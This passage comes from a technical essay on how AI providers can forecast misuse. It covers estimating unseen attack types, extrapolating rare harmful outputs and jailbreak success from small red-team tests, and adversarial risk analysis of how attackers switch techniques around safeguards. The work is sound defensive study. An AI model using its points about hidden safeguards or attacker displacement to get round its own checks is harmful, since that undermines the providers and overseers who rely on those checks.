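With θ = 2, σ = 0.25 and 40 known types among 600 attempts, this again gives an estimate of 2%. The estimate falls to 1.9% after 50 more attempts that all use one new method, but rises to 3.8% if each of the 50 uses a different new method. Favaro and colleagues show that this model agrees with a smoothed version of the Good-Turing estimate for large samples.

All these models assume that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, trace this assumption to the philosophical principle that the future will resemble the past. Adaptive attackers break it. If the 12 types seen once are spread evenly over a year, 2% is a reasonable forecast. But if all 12 appeared among the 40 attempts in the fortnight after a new safeguard, attackers were probably looking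 for alternatives. The formulas still give 2%, although 30% of that fortnight's attempts were of types seen only once, and the next safeguard may cause a similar burst.

### Gaps in the category scheme

An attack counts as a new type only if reviewers recognise it as one. If reviewers sort attempts into four broad categories and each contains many attempts, no type appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero whatever attackers are doing.

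Even a detailed classification scheme can miss new behaviour. Every observation in the study of 832 banned accounts fitted an existing entry in ATT&CK, so a check for leftover cases would have suggested that the scheme was complete. But it had no entry for the autonomous orchestration that distinguished the espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues report that ATT&CK also lacks entries for a model's real-time decisions to change course and for steps it carries out without human intervention.

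The complete fit is weak evidence, because the researchers recorded each case as a list of techniques to match to ATT&CK. If a model ran 30 known techniques by itself, the record would list them without showing that the model had worked alone. Adding one more technique to the list wouldn't fully solve this, because autonomy concerns how the steps fit together. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones. A provider could do something similar by recording how much of the work the model did without human direction in each case.

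When a provider adds a category, the earlier records have no count for it, rather than a count of zero, because nobody was looking for it. The rule of three applies only to old cases that reviewers have examined again with the new category in mind, and the provider may have deleted the conversations needed for that review.

### Forecasting rare failures of the model

A provider can also look for rare events by testing the model, but a test of 1,000 queries may miss a harmful output that will appear among 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* presents a way to predict such outputs from the smaller test. The researchers estimated the probability that each query would produce the harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that has never produced the output may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

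The method extrapolates the highest of these probabilities. Let p be the highest success probability among n queries. The researchers assume that −log p shrinks as a power of n, so log(−log p) plotted against log n is a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment. The table shows an invented model for which −log p halves each time n grows tenfold.

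| Number of queries | −log p for the best query | Its success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but the trend suggests that a test of 100,000 would include one query that causes a failure about one time in seven.

To check the method, the researchers tested 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast how well the best query among 10,000 to 90,000 would work. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging whole answers. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low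 34% of the time. In a smaller experiment with full answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the best query would succeed more than half the time.

This method forecasts the model's failures under a fixed distribution of queries. It does not forecast who will attack, how often, or by what method, so the analyst has to supply the number and kind of queries. The forecast may no longer apply if attackers switch to another kind of query.

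Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a reply starting with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. They also had a model guard a password against several families of attack. Using only the mildest family for the test and the others for the deployment raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. They argue that if results on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can succeed.

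Other methods for estimating rare failures have the same limit. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use 100 tries to predict attack success rates over 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, but warn that the fitted values may change with the set of queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often artificially generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. They reach the rare cases through a series of less rare ones and multiply the probabilities of each step, so three steps of 10% each give 0.1%. They describe their results as reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

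### Weighting by severity

Rare categories deserve this effort because a category's share of attempts can differ greatly from its share of the harm. In the hypothetical month below, a fraud attempt causes one unit of harm on average, counting the many attempts that cause none.

| Category | Attempts | Share of attempts | Average harm per attempt | Expected harm | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
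| Fraud | 6,990 | 69.9% | 1 | 6,990 | 10% |
| Intrusion | 3,000 | 30.0% | 5 | 15,000 | 21% |
| Weapons | 10 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 69% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | | 71,990 | 100% |

Weapons attempts are 0.1% of all attempts but account for more than two thirds of the expected harm. A 20% error in the number of fraud attempts would change the total harm by only 2%. But a count of ten weapons attempts in a month is compatible with an underlying average of about 5 to 18, so the total harm could be between 47,000 and 112,000 units. The provider would therefore learn more about the total harm from a better estimate of weapons attempts than from a perfect count of fraud attempts.

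A category can matter even when reviewers find no cases in it. If they had found no weapons attempts among the 10,000, then by the rule of three, the average could still be as high as three a month. At 5,000 units of harm each, three attempts would cause as much expected harm as all 3,000 intrusion attempts.

The result also depends on the severity figure, which usually comes from expert judgement. If a weapons attempt caused an average of 500 units of harm instead of 5,000, the category's share of the total would fall to 19%. The risk scores that Guru and colleagues gave to banned accounts can't replace this figure, because an account that scores 100 doesn't necessarily cause twice the harm of one that scores 50.

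The Good-Turing estimate can be more useful when limited to severe types, because most new types may be harmless variations. If reviewers judge two of the 12 types seen once to be severe, the chance that the next attempt is of a new and severe type is about 2/600, or 0.33%. That figure is based on only two observations, so the true chance could easily be several times higher or lower.

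## Forecasting attacks by modelling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) uses attackers' incentives to forecast how they would respond to a safeguard that the provider hasn't built yet, when there are no responses to count. The analyst lists what an attacker could do, estimates the resources each option would take and how likely it is to work, and finds the option the attacker would prefer. Because outsiders don't know an attacker's values and beliefs, the result is a probability for each option. When the provider considers a new defence, the analyst repeats the analysis with that defence included to get new probabilities.

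### Game theory, risk analysis and ARA

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced the method and applied it mainly to auctions, where a bidder has to guess what rivals will offer. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) then applied it to standard models of terrorism. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015) is a book on the method.

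According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, classical game theory treats the opponent as a perfect reasoner, while classical risk analysis treats the opponent like nature, which has no aims.

Game theorists usually solve both sides' problems together by assuming common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's preferences and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. A more flexible version allows several types of opponent but still assumes that both sides agree on how likely each type is. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where each side tries to conceal information. Banks and colleagues add that game theory tends to lead to expensive defences because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, but they accept that none of the usual objections to game theory is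 decisive.

ARA analyses the problem from one side only, so a provider that uses it needs its own beliefs about attackers but doesn't have to assume that attackers share them. But Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before acting, ARA leads to the same decision as the version of game theory with several types of opponent. In that case, ARA contributes a procedure for working out what the types are and how likely each one is.

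### The defender's problem

Write d for a defence the provider could choose, a for an attack and s for the outcome, such as success or failure. The provider needs three things:

- p(a | d), the probability that the attacker chooses a when the defence is d
- p(s | d, a), the probability of each outcome given the defence and the attack
- u(d, a, s), the provider's utility, a number that measures how good or bad the result is, including the cost of the defence

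The expected utility of a defence is

ψ(d) = Σₐ p(a | d) × Σₛ p(s | d, a) × u(d, a, s)

The inner sum averages over the outcomes of one attack, and the outer sum averages over the attacks. The provider calculates ψ(d) for every defence it can afford and chooses the defence with the highest value.

Ordinary methods can supply two of the three inputs. Red-team tests help estimate how often an attack succeeds, and managers can say how much they would pay to avoid a given harm. The third input is a forecast of the attacker's action, which Banks and colleagues describe as the hardest to obtain. This forecast, p(a | d), can differ from one defence to the next, unlike a forecast from past counts.

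### The attacker's problem as the defender sees it

To get p(a | d), the analyst looks at the decision from the attacker's side. Suppose that the attacker can see the defence and wants the highest expected utility. For each attack, that expected utility is

ψ_A(a, d) = Σₛ p_A(s | d, a) × u_A(a, s)

Here u_A is the attacker's utility and p_A is the attacker's own belief about the chance of each outcome, which may be wrong. If the analyst knew both, the forecast would be certain, because only one attack would come out best (apart from ties). Since the analyst knows neither, ARA replaces them with random quantities, U_A and P_A, whose distributions describe what the analyst thinks they might be. The forecast is then

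p(a | d) = the probability that a gives the highest value of Σₛ P_A(s | d, a) × U_A(a, s)

Few realistic problems have an exact solution, so analysts usually estimate this probability by simulation. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, set out the procedure step by step. For an attacker who sees the defence, it comes down to this:

1. Draw one imaginary attacker by picking a set of values and beliefs from the distributions.
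2. Calculate the expected utility of every option for that attacker under defence d.
3. Record the option with the highest expected utility.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which a came out best is the estimate of p(a | d).
5. Do the same for every other defence.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) gives a small example in which the attacker can only attack or stay away. For the attacker, a failed attack has utility 0, a successful one has utility 1, and staying away has a utility u between the two. The attacker attacks if they think the chance of success is higher than u. (For someone who cares only about average profit, u is the cost of an attack divided by the benefit of a success.) The analyst is unsure of u but estimates it at one third on average, and thinks the attacker sees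 a 50–100% chance of success without a defence and a 10–40% chance with one. In a simulation of a million attackers, the probability of attack is 92% without the defence and 43% with it.

A second example in the same work uses the forecast to choose a defence. A user can pay €150,000 for a safe connection, use a risky one for free, or use the risky one with a €50,000 security key. In the simulation, the chance of attack is 66% without the key and 23% with it. An attack costs the user €120,000 on average without the key and €60,000 with it. Including the price of the key, the average total cost is about €79,000 without the key and €64,000 with it, so the key is the recommended option because it is the cheapest.

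Ríos Insua and colleagues also argue that this approach gives more precise probabilities than asking experts directly how likely an attack is, but their evidence doesn't support that. They compare the variance of possible expert answers, about 0.056, with the variance between repeated runs of the simulation, about 0.000022. The second figure is almost exactly the random error of a simulation with 10,000 draws, so running more draws would shrink it without adding any information about attackers. Breaking the question into parts may still help, since a person who knows what stolen data sells for can judge just that part. The researchers planned experiments with people to check whether it does.

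### Two techniques and one safeguard

The following example is invented. An attacker would gain v from a success, and the provider knows only that v lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Technique 1 succeeds half the time and costs 10 to try. Technique 2 succeeds 30% of the time and costs 5. The attacker knows these figures, sees any safeguard and wants the highest average profit, which is

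- 0.5v − 10 for technique 1
- 0.3v − 5 for technique 2
- 0 for not attacking

The provider then considers a safeguard that cuts the success rate of technique 1 to 0.4, so the technique's average profit becomes 0.4v − 10. The table shows what each of five simulated attackers would do.

| v | Profit from technique 1 | Profit from technique 2 | Choice | Profit from technique 1 with safeguard | Choice with safeguard |
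|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −4.0 | −1.4 | No attack | −5.2 | No attack |
| 22 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Technique 2 | −1.2 | Technique 2 |
| 38 | 9.0 | 6.4 | Technique 1 | 5.2 | Technique 2 |
| 60 | 20.0 | 13.0 | Technique 1 | 14.0 | Technique 1 |
| 91 | 35.5 | 22.3 | Technique 1 | 26.4 | Technique 1 |

Only the attacker with v = 38 switches. A real simulation would use thousands of draws. With 1,000 draws, an estimate near 8% would typically be within about 1.7 percentage points of the exact answer.

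This example can be solved exactly. Technique 2 makes a profit when 0.3v > 5, which means v is above 16.7. Technique 1 is more profitable than technique 2 when 0.5v − 10 > 0.3v − 5, which means v is above 25. Attackers with v below 16.7 therefore don't attack, those between 16.7 and 25 use technique 2, and those above 25 use technique 1. Since v is uniform from 0 to 100, the widths of these ranges give probabilities of 16.7%, 8.3% and 75%.

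With the safeguard, technique 1 beats technique 2 only when 0.4v − 10 > 0.3v − 5, or v > 50. Attackers with v between 25 and 50 switch to technique 2.

| | Before the safeguard | After it, assuming the old choices | After it, using ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Technique 2 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| No attack | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Successful attack | 40% | 32.5% | 30% |

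An analyst who relied on the old log would expect 8.3% of potential attackers to use technique 2, a quarter of the ARA forecast. With 1,000 potential attackers, a review team that planned for 83 such attempts would face 333. The analyst's estimate of overall successes would be closer, at 32.5% of potential attackers instead of 30%. Displacement slightly lowers the number of successes here because attackers who switch leave a technique that now works 40% of the time for one that works 30% of the time but costs half as much.

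The gap can still change a decision. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, each success costs the provider €1,000 and the safeguard costs €90,000. If we forecast from the attackers' old choices, the safeguard prevents 75 successes and saves €75,000, which is less than it costs. Under ARA, it prevents 100 successes and saves €100,000, so the provider should buy it.

The old log is much less useful for forecasting attacks when safeguards are stronger. The next table shows what happens as the provider lowers the success rate of technique 1, again for 1,000 potential attackers.

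| Success rate of technique 1 | Use technique 1 | Use technique 2 | Successes, assuming the old choices | Successes, using ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 750 | 83 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 333 | 325 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 833 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 833 | 100 | 250 |

Once the rate falls to 0.35, nobody in the model uses technique 1, so further work against it achieves nothing. An analyst using the old log would keep predicting improvement, and at 0.1 would expect 100 successes when the model gives 250. These safeguards deter nobody, because technique 2 remains profitable for everyone who was attacking before. To get below 250 successes, the provider must also make technique 2 less attractive.

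### Attackers who cannot see the safeguard

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker sees what the provider has done before acting. This is true of some safeguards, such as refusals, which are visible to anyone who sends the request. A provider can keep other safeguards secret, such as a classifier that flags conversations for later review.

An attacker who can't see the defence has to guess it. In ARA, the attacker then averages over the defences that might be in place, weighting each by how likely it seems:

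ψ_A(a) = Σ_d p_A(d) × Σₛ p_A(s | d, a) × u_A(a, s)

The analyst also needs a distribution for p_A(d), the attacker's belief about what the provider has done. In the invented example, suppose the provider has installed the safeguard that cuts technique 1 to 0.4, but attackers think there is only a 50% chance that it is installed. They will act as if technique 1 succeeds 45% of the time, so they will prefer it to technique 2 when v is above 33.3. The forecast becomes 66.7% for technique 1, 16.7% for technique 2 and 16.7% for no attack. If the provider doesn't know what probability attackers would assign, it can draw a different one between 0 and 1 for each simulated attacker, which gives about 65%, 18% and 17%.

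If attackers don't suspect the safeguard, they choose as they did before and the old log gives the right forecast. The same log can give a bad forecast for a visible safeguard of equal strength. Secrecy can also help or hurt the provider, depending on how strong the safeguard is. A safeguard that cuts technique 1's success rate to 0.4 leads to 300 successes if attackers can see it and 325 if they can't, while one that cuts the rate to 0.1 leads to 250 if they can see it and 100 if they can't. Secrecy may not last, because attackers who fail more often than they expected will begin to suspect a safeguard.

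In Rios and Rios Insua's example, a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and hijackers decide whether to attack without knowing if any are on board. The government thinks it faces one class of attacker with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. It believes the first class can analyse the government's decision, so it has to model how those attackers see its goals and beliefs. It has no such information about the second class, so it assigns a rough distribution directly.

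Modelling an attacker who models the defender can go on without end, since the attacker may also think about what the defender expects. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to put in. At that point they use a distribution that expresses ignorance, and they require the analyst to check how much the answer depends on it. (Level-k thinking is a name for this ladder of reasoning.)

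Many real attackers see only part of the defence. Rios Insua and colleagues think that partial knowledge is the most common case in security, especially when the attacker moves second but the defender keeps some information private. For example, a user who gets a refusal learns that a safeguard exists but not what triggers it. The analyst can model this by letting simulated attackers see the defence but making them uncertain about how well it works.

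### Outcomes, motives and ways of deciding

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have chosen. Epistemic uncertainty is about what the attacker values, believes and can do. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker decides.

In the invented example, the success rates describe aleatory uncertainty. If exactly 333 people use technique 2, about 100 should succeed, but chance alone could easily make the number 90 or 110. The provider can estimate these rates from tests and records in the usual way.

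The distribution of v expresses epistemic uncertainty and can describe two situations. In the first, 1,000 attackers each have their own v, and the number who use technique 2 after the weaker safeguard will be 333, give or take about 30. In the second, all attackers share a single v that the provider doesn't know, such as the market price of a certain kind of stolen data. There is then a one-third chance that they all use technique 2, and otherwise none do. The forecast for a single attacker is 33.3% in both cases, but a provider that has to plan for a bad month needs to know which case it is in. Often it will face a mixture, in which attackers share a market price but their individual values vary around it.

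Concept uncertainty is uncertainty about whether attackers choose the technique with the highest average profit, as the forecast assumes. Some may copy what worked last time, and others may not calculate at all. Banks and colleagues let the analyst combine several decision rules, each with its own probability. If 30% of the attackers in the example stick to their old technique out of habit and 70% choose the most profitable one, the forecast for technique 2 is 0.3 × 8.3% + 0.7 × 33.3%, or about 26%. Simulating more attackers won't reveal an error in the 30%, because that figure is an input to the simulation.

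### A company and its rival

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The case is a simplified version of a real one, with the data disguised. The company had to choose a set of protections and an insurance policy for one year.

The researchers treated fire and computer viruses as chance events, the latter because most viruses spread without a particular target. They estimated the probability of fire at about 2% a year, using five years of fire brigade records with 147 fires among industrial buildings. The remaining danger was a competitor that might flood the company's website with traffic to make it unavailable and take its customers. Because this competitor could adapt to the company's protection, the researchers modelled its decision.

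The simulated competitor sees the protection and decides how many times to attack, from 0 to 30. Each attempt costs €792. The competitor gains whatever business the company loses, up to €1.5 million, but each attempt carries a 0.2% chance of being caught, which would cost it about €2.43 million. The model includes uncertainty around most of these figures and assumes that the competitor likes taking risks. The simulation covers 1,000 competitors for each level of protection, measured by how much traffic it can absorb in gigabits per second (Gbps).

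All of the simulated competitors attacked when the protection was 10 Gbps or less, and none attacked when it was 1,000 Gbps, the largest level. They most often chose to make 29 or 30 attempts when there was no protection, but the number of attempts varied widely at 10 Gbps.

The researchers used these forecasts to analyse the company's decision, which had 40 combinations of protections and four insurance options. The best choice was comprehensive insurance and three protections costing €15,750 in total: the 1,000 Gbps protection, a firewall and a fire-protection system. It did not include staff training in security procedures. The best few combinations had almost the same expected utility (0.9954, 0.9950 and 0.9949), and the researchers note that such small differences make it important to test how the answer changes with the inputs.

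The forecast that the competitor always attacks deserves that test in particular, because it seems to depend heavily on the competitor's supposed taste for risk. On the paper's average figures, only about 3% of attempts would overwhelm the 10 Gbps protection, so an attempt would bring the competitor roughly €1,200 on average. It would cost €792 plus an expected €4,860 in penalties. A competitor that cared only about average profit would not attack, and in that case the company could buy the 10 Gbps protection instead and save €7,200.

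### A spam filter that expects changes

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) used ARA inside a detector in *Adversarial classification*. A spam filter normally learns which words are common in spam and which in legitimate mail. Spammers can respond by altering their messages, and the filter then classifies those messages using statistics that no longer apply.

The new filter considers every original message that a spammer could have turned into the one it received. It weights each original by how common it is in spam and by the probability that a spammer would have made that particular change:

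p(received message | spam) = Σ p(original | spam) × p(spammer changes the original into the received message)

ARA estimates the last term by simulating spammers with different gains, costs, attitudes to risk and beliefs about the filter, and counting how often each change is the spammer's best choice. The filter then compares the result with the probability of receiving the same message from an innocent sender, allowing for how bad each kind of mistake would be.

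Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. They trained it on three quarters of the emails and let a simulated spammer change at most one word in each spam message in the rest. A standard filter classified 76.1% of these remaining emails correctly and missed half of the spam, while the new filter classified 91.9% correctly and missed 17.7%.

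This test favoured the filter, because the simulated spammer's gains and costs were the averages assumed in the filter's model. The researchers therefore also tried spammers whose beliefs about the filter differed from those in the model. The filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every case. A game-theoretic filter, whose model treated the spammer's beliefs as known exactly, did about as well when the assumed beliefs were close to the spammer's actual ones and worse when they were further off.

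When the simulated spammer could change two words, a faster version of the new filter still beat the standard one on three collections of emails. On two of them, the standard filter missed all the spam. However, computation grows quickly with the number of changes the filter has to consider. The faster version checks only a sample of the possible original emails. When it checked half of them in the one-word test, it typically took half as long, and its accuracy fell only to 90.5%.

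The filter may also miss spam from spammers who don't adapt. The simulated spammer can change a word with very little effort, so the filter assigns a low probability to spam arriving unaltered. An AI provider that built a similar detector would need to assign some probability to attackers carrying on as before.

### ARA and providers' misuse logs

A limited search found no published ARA study that uses an AI provider's misuse logs, although one may exist. Joshi and colleagues list applications up to 2019 that include piracy at sea, urban security and online surveillance of terrorists, but not the misuse of AI models. The 2020 overview by Banks and colleagues doesn't mention AI misuse either. The two applications above used simulated attacks and based their figures for the attackers' goals on assumptions and expert judgement.

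Banks and colleagues named learning from repeated attacks as an open topic for ARA. Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, argue that the usual simulations can't be updated as new evidence arrives. They instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which an observation about one updates the probabilities of the others. Their examples cover a defender who sees the attacks and one who sees only the consequences. The numbers are illustrative, but of the published work found, this comes closest to updating an ARA model from a log.

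A provider that tried it could check only some parts of the model against a log. In the example with two techniques, the log contains 833 attempts for every 1,000 potential attackers. It does not record the other 167, who stay away. Technique 1 accounts for 90% of the attempts and technique 2 for 10%. If the real log showed a 60% to 40% split, the provider would know that something in the model was wrong.

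But a perfect match would not confirm the forecast. Everyone who uses technique 1 before the safeguard has a v above 25, but we can't tell from the log how far above. All 750 of these people would switch to technique 2 after the safeguard if their values were between 25 and 50, and none would if their values were above 50. The forecast that a third will switch comes entirely from assuming that v is uniform.

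The provider therefore needs evidence about what attackers stand to gain and what resources each technique takes. This evidence may come from criminal markets, court cases or investigators who have followed a group for some time. Some of it concerns the AI system itself. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that AI can let attackers automate work across many targets and can remove the need for specialist skills. In an ARA model, automation would raise the gain from a success, and removing the need for skills would reduce the resources an attempt takes.

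Data from an earlier, smaller change in defences would also help. Suppose the provider had once cut the success rate of technique 1 from 0.5 to 0.45, and attackers had noticed. In the model, everyone with v between 25 and 33.3 would have switched to technique 2, doubling its users from 83 to 167. If the actual number stayed at 83, few attackers have values in that range, and the provider should expect less switching than the uniform distribution implies.

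## Choosing between models of how attackers decide

The forecast for the two techniques assumed that attackers see the safeguard and choose the most profitable option. An analyst who assumed something else would need different information and get a different forecast. ARA can use almost any decision rule for the attacker, so the analyst has to choose one.

### Six assumptions about attackers

Suppose a provider can guard only one of two methods, A and B, each week, and attackers can't see which. Last week it guarded B, and most attempts in the log used A. A level-0 attacker uses A out of habit. A level-1 attacker also uses A, expecting the provider to keep guarding B. A level-2 attacker uses B, expecting the provider to study the log and guard A. The level-0 and level-1 attackers look the same in the log, but they would behave differently if the provider changed its routine. According to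 Banks and colleagues, studies find that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

At the Nash equilibrium of this game, the provider guards A or B at random with equal probability. It then stops half of the attempts, whichever method attackers use. The provider described earlier did much worse, because its predictable use of past counts let an attacker succeed every week. But if 90% of attackers use A out of habit, always guarding A stops 90% of attempts, while the equilibrium strategy still stops only half.

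Worst-case planning assumes that attackers do whatever hurts the provider most. In the two-technique example, all 1,000 potential attackers would use the technique with the higher success rate, giving 500 successes without the safeguard and 400 with it. The ARA forecasts were 400 and 300. The safeguard prevents 100 successes under both methods, but worst-case planning overstates how many remain.

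Quantal response assumes that attackers choose better options more often, but not always. If U is the value of an option to the attacker, the probability of choosing option i is

q(i) = e^(λU(i)) / (sum of e^(λU) over all options)

The number λ (lambda, here unrelated to the attack rate) measures how consistently attackers choose the best option. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect choice. For example, after the safeguard, the simulated attacker with v = 38 could expect a profit of 6.4 from technique 2, 5.2 from technique 1 and 0 from staying away. With λ = 0.5, this attacker uses technique 2 with probability 63% and technique 1 with probability 35%, and otherwise stays away. With λ = 5, the attacker uses technique 2 with probability above 99%.

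| Model | Assumption about attackers | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | They keep to their habits | Past counts or expert opinion |
| Level-1 | They respond to a provider that acts from habit | Their goals and beliefs, including what they expect the provider to do |
| Level-2 | They respond to a provider that has studied their habits | The same, plus their view of the provider's goals and beliefs |
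| Equilibrium | Both sides respond as well as possible to each other | Both sides' goals and beliefs, which each side is assumed to know |
| Worst case | They do the most harmful thing available | The provider's own losses |
| Quantal response | They choose better options more often | The value of each option to them, and λ |

If attackers can see the safeguard, they don't have to guess what the provider will do, so the levels above 0 in level-k thinking no longer differ. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) leaves level-k thinking out of its models for this reason.

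### The dispute over equilibrium

Banks and colleagues object to equilibrium models for several reasons besides the unrealistic assumption of common knowledge. Experiments repeatedly find that people don't behave as game theory prescribes. A game may have several equilibria, and a provider that prepares for one may face attackers who are playing another. The solutions are hard to compute for realistic problems and can be sensitive to figures about the attacker that the standard analysis treats as exact.

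ARA builds on an older Bayesian approach in which a player assigns probabilities to the opponent's actions and chooses the best response. The economist John Harsanyi objected that this approach leaves out useful information, since an opponent's rationality limits which probabilities are reasonable. Another economist, Roger Myerson, objected that it is circular. To forecast what attackers will do, the provider has to work out what they expect the provider to do, but the provider is making the forecast in order to decide that.

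ARA partly addresses Harsanyi's objection, because the analyst derives the probabilities from a model of the attacker's decision. It addresses Myerson's less well. The analyst can make the problem solvable by ending the circular reasoning with a distribution that expresses ignorance, but the result then depends on where the analyst stopped.

When attackers can see a safeguard, there is no circle, and most of this dispute disappears. ARA then agrees with the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is game theory's solution when there are several types of opponent. They agree because each simulated attacker, with one set of values and beliefs, is what game theorists call a type, and both methods average over the types in the same way. When attackers can't see the safeguard, the two methods can recommend different defences.

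ARA's weakness is that the analyst must make many judgements. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an organisation considers three defences against an employee who can launch a small, medium or large attack. The analyst needs nine probability distributions just for the employee's beliefs about success, and more for the chance of being caught, the organisation's later response and the employee's goals. Joshi and colleagues count in ARA's favour that a simultaneous game with n players requires only n − 1 distributions, while Bayesian game theory requires n(n − 1), which is two rather than six for three players. But they get this low number by counting everything about an opponent as one distribution.

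The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of targets. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* presents a model whose exact solution takes just over a million computations with two targets and about 10 quadrillion with five, so the paper develops an approximate method for larger problems.

It is also unclear how much errors in the judgements matter. Banks and colleagues report that ARA's recommendations tend to be more robust than those of a Nash equilibrium because they allow for uncertainty about the attacker. But a distribution can still give most of its probability to the wrong values, and Joshi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no one had yet developed methods for testing ARA against such errors.

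### Letting the log weigh the models

An analyst who can't choose between models can keep several and give each a probability. Joshi and colleagues do this with two models of the employee's attack, one of which includes the organisation's culture. The table shows the expected utility of each defence.

| Defence | Without culture | With culture | Weighted 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that detects unusual activity and tracks data | 8.8 | −7.2 | −2.4 |
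| Security measures and staff training | −10.7 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| Random audits | −48.2 | −107.6 | −89.8 |

With these weights, training is the best choice, and it remains so until the weight on the model without culture exceeds about 53%. The organisation therefore only needs to judge whether the weight is above or below that figure.

Those weights came from judgement. Once a provider has installed a safeguard, it can revise them with Bayes' rule. In the two-technique example, the static model, in which attackers keep to their old choices, predicts that 10% of attempts after the safeguard will use technique 2. The choice model, in which they pick the most profitable option, predicts 40%. Suppose that 12 of the first 40 attempts use technique 2. The choice model gave this result a higher probability by a factor of

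(0.4 / 0.1)^12 × (0.6 / 0.9)^28 ≈ 197

The choice model now has a probability of 99.5% if the analyst initially considered the two models equally likely, and about 96% if the analyst initially considered the static model nine times as likely as the choice model.

This calculation requires the attempts to be independent. If ten actors made the 40 attempts, four each, and three of them used technique 2, the factor would be less than 4.

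### Uncertainty about the model and mixed populations

The observed share, 30%, lies between the two predictions. The choice model may be right and the share low by chance, or some attackers may adapt while others don't. If two thirds follow the choice model and one third keep to their habits, the expected share is ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 10% = 30%.

A mixed population is different from doubt about which model is true, although the two can give the same forecast for a single attempt. An analyst who gives the choice model a probability of two thirds and the static model one third also expects the next attempt to use technique 2 with probability 30%. Over the next 400 attempts, a mixed population should use technique 2 about 120 times. The analyst who doubts which model is true should instead expect about 160 uses if the choice model is right, or about 40 if the static model is right. A provider that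 staffed its review team for 120 would have too few reviewers in the first case and too many in the second.

The mixture fits the 12 attempts out of 40 about 2.4 times as well as the pure choice model does. This overstates the mixture's advantage, because we picked the two-thirds share after seeing the data. If we instead treat every share of adaptive attackers as equally likely beforehand, the ratio falls to about 1.3, so 40 attempts provide almost no evidence about whether the population is mixed. If 120 of 400 attempts had used technique 2, the same comparison would favour a mixture by more than 1,000 to 1.

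If an analyst considered only the two pure models, Bayes' rule would make the choice model practically certain after those 400 attempts, because it is much closer to the data than the static model. The analyst would then keep forecasting 40% even though the log showed 30%. Because Bayes' rule compares only the models it is given, the analyst should include mixtures from the start and check whether the favoured model could plausibly have produced the data.

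Even a large sample might not identify the cause. Suppose every attacker adapts but thinks there is only an 80% chance that the safeguard is in place. They act as if technique 1 succeeds 42% of the time, and 30% of attempts again use technique 2. More data under the same safeguard can't separate this explanation from the mixture, but a stronger safeguard could. If the provider cut technique 1's success rate to 10% and these attackers were again 80% sure of it, they would all switch to technique 2. In the mixed population, the third who don't adapt would carry on as before, and technique 2 would account for only 70% of attempts.

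### An experiment on forecasting opponents

Most inputs to these models are judgements about people the analyst has never met. ARA's developers argued that experts forecast better when they judge an opponent's goals and chances separately. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 96 people in Spain. In April 2019, the participants forecast whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition.

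For each question, participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act and the person's actual chance of success, before answering the original question again. Their pay depended partly on how accurate their forecasts were.

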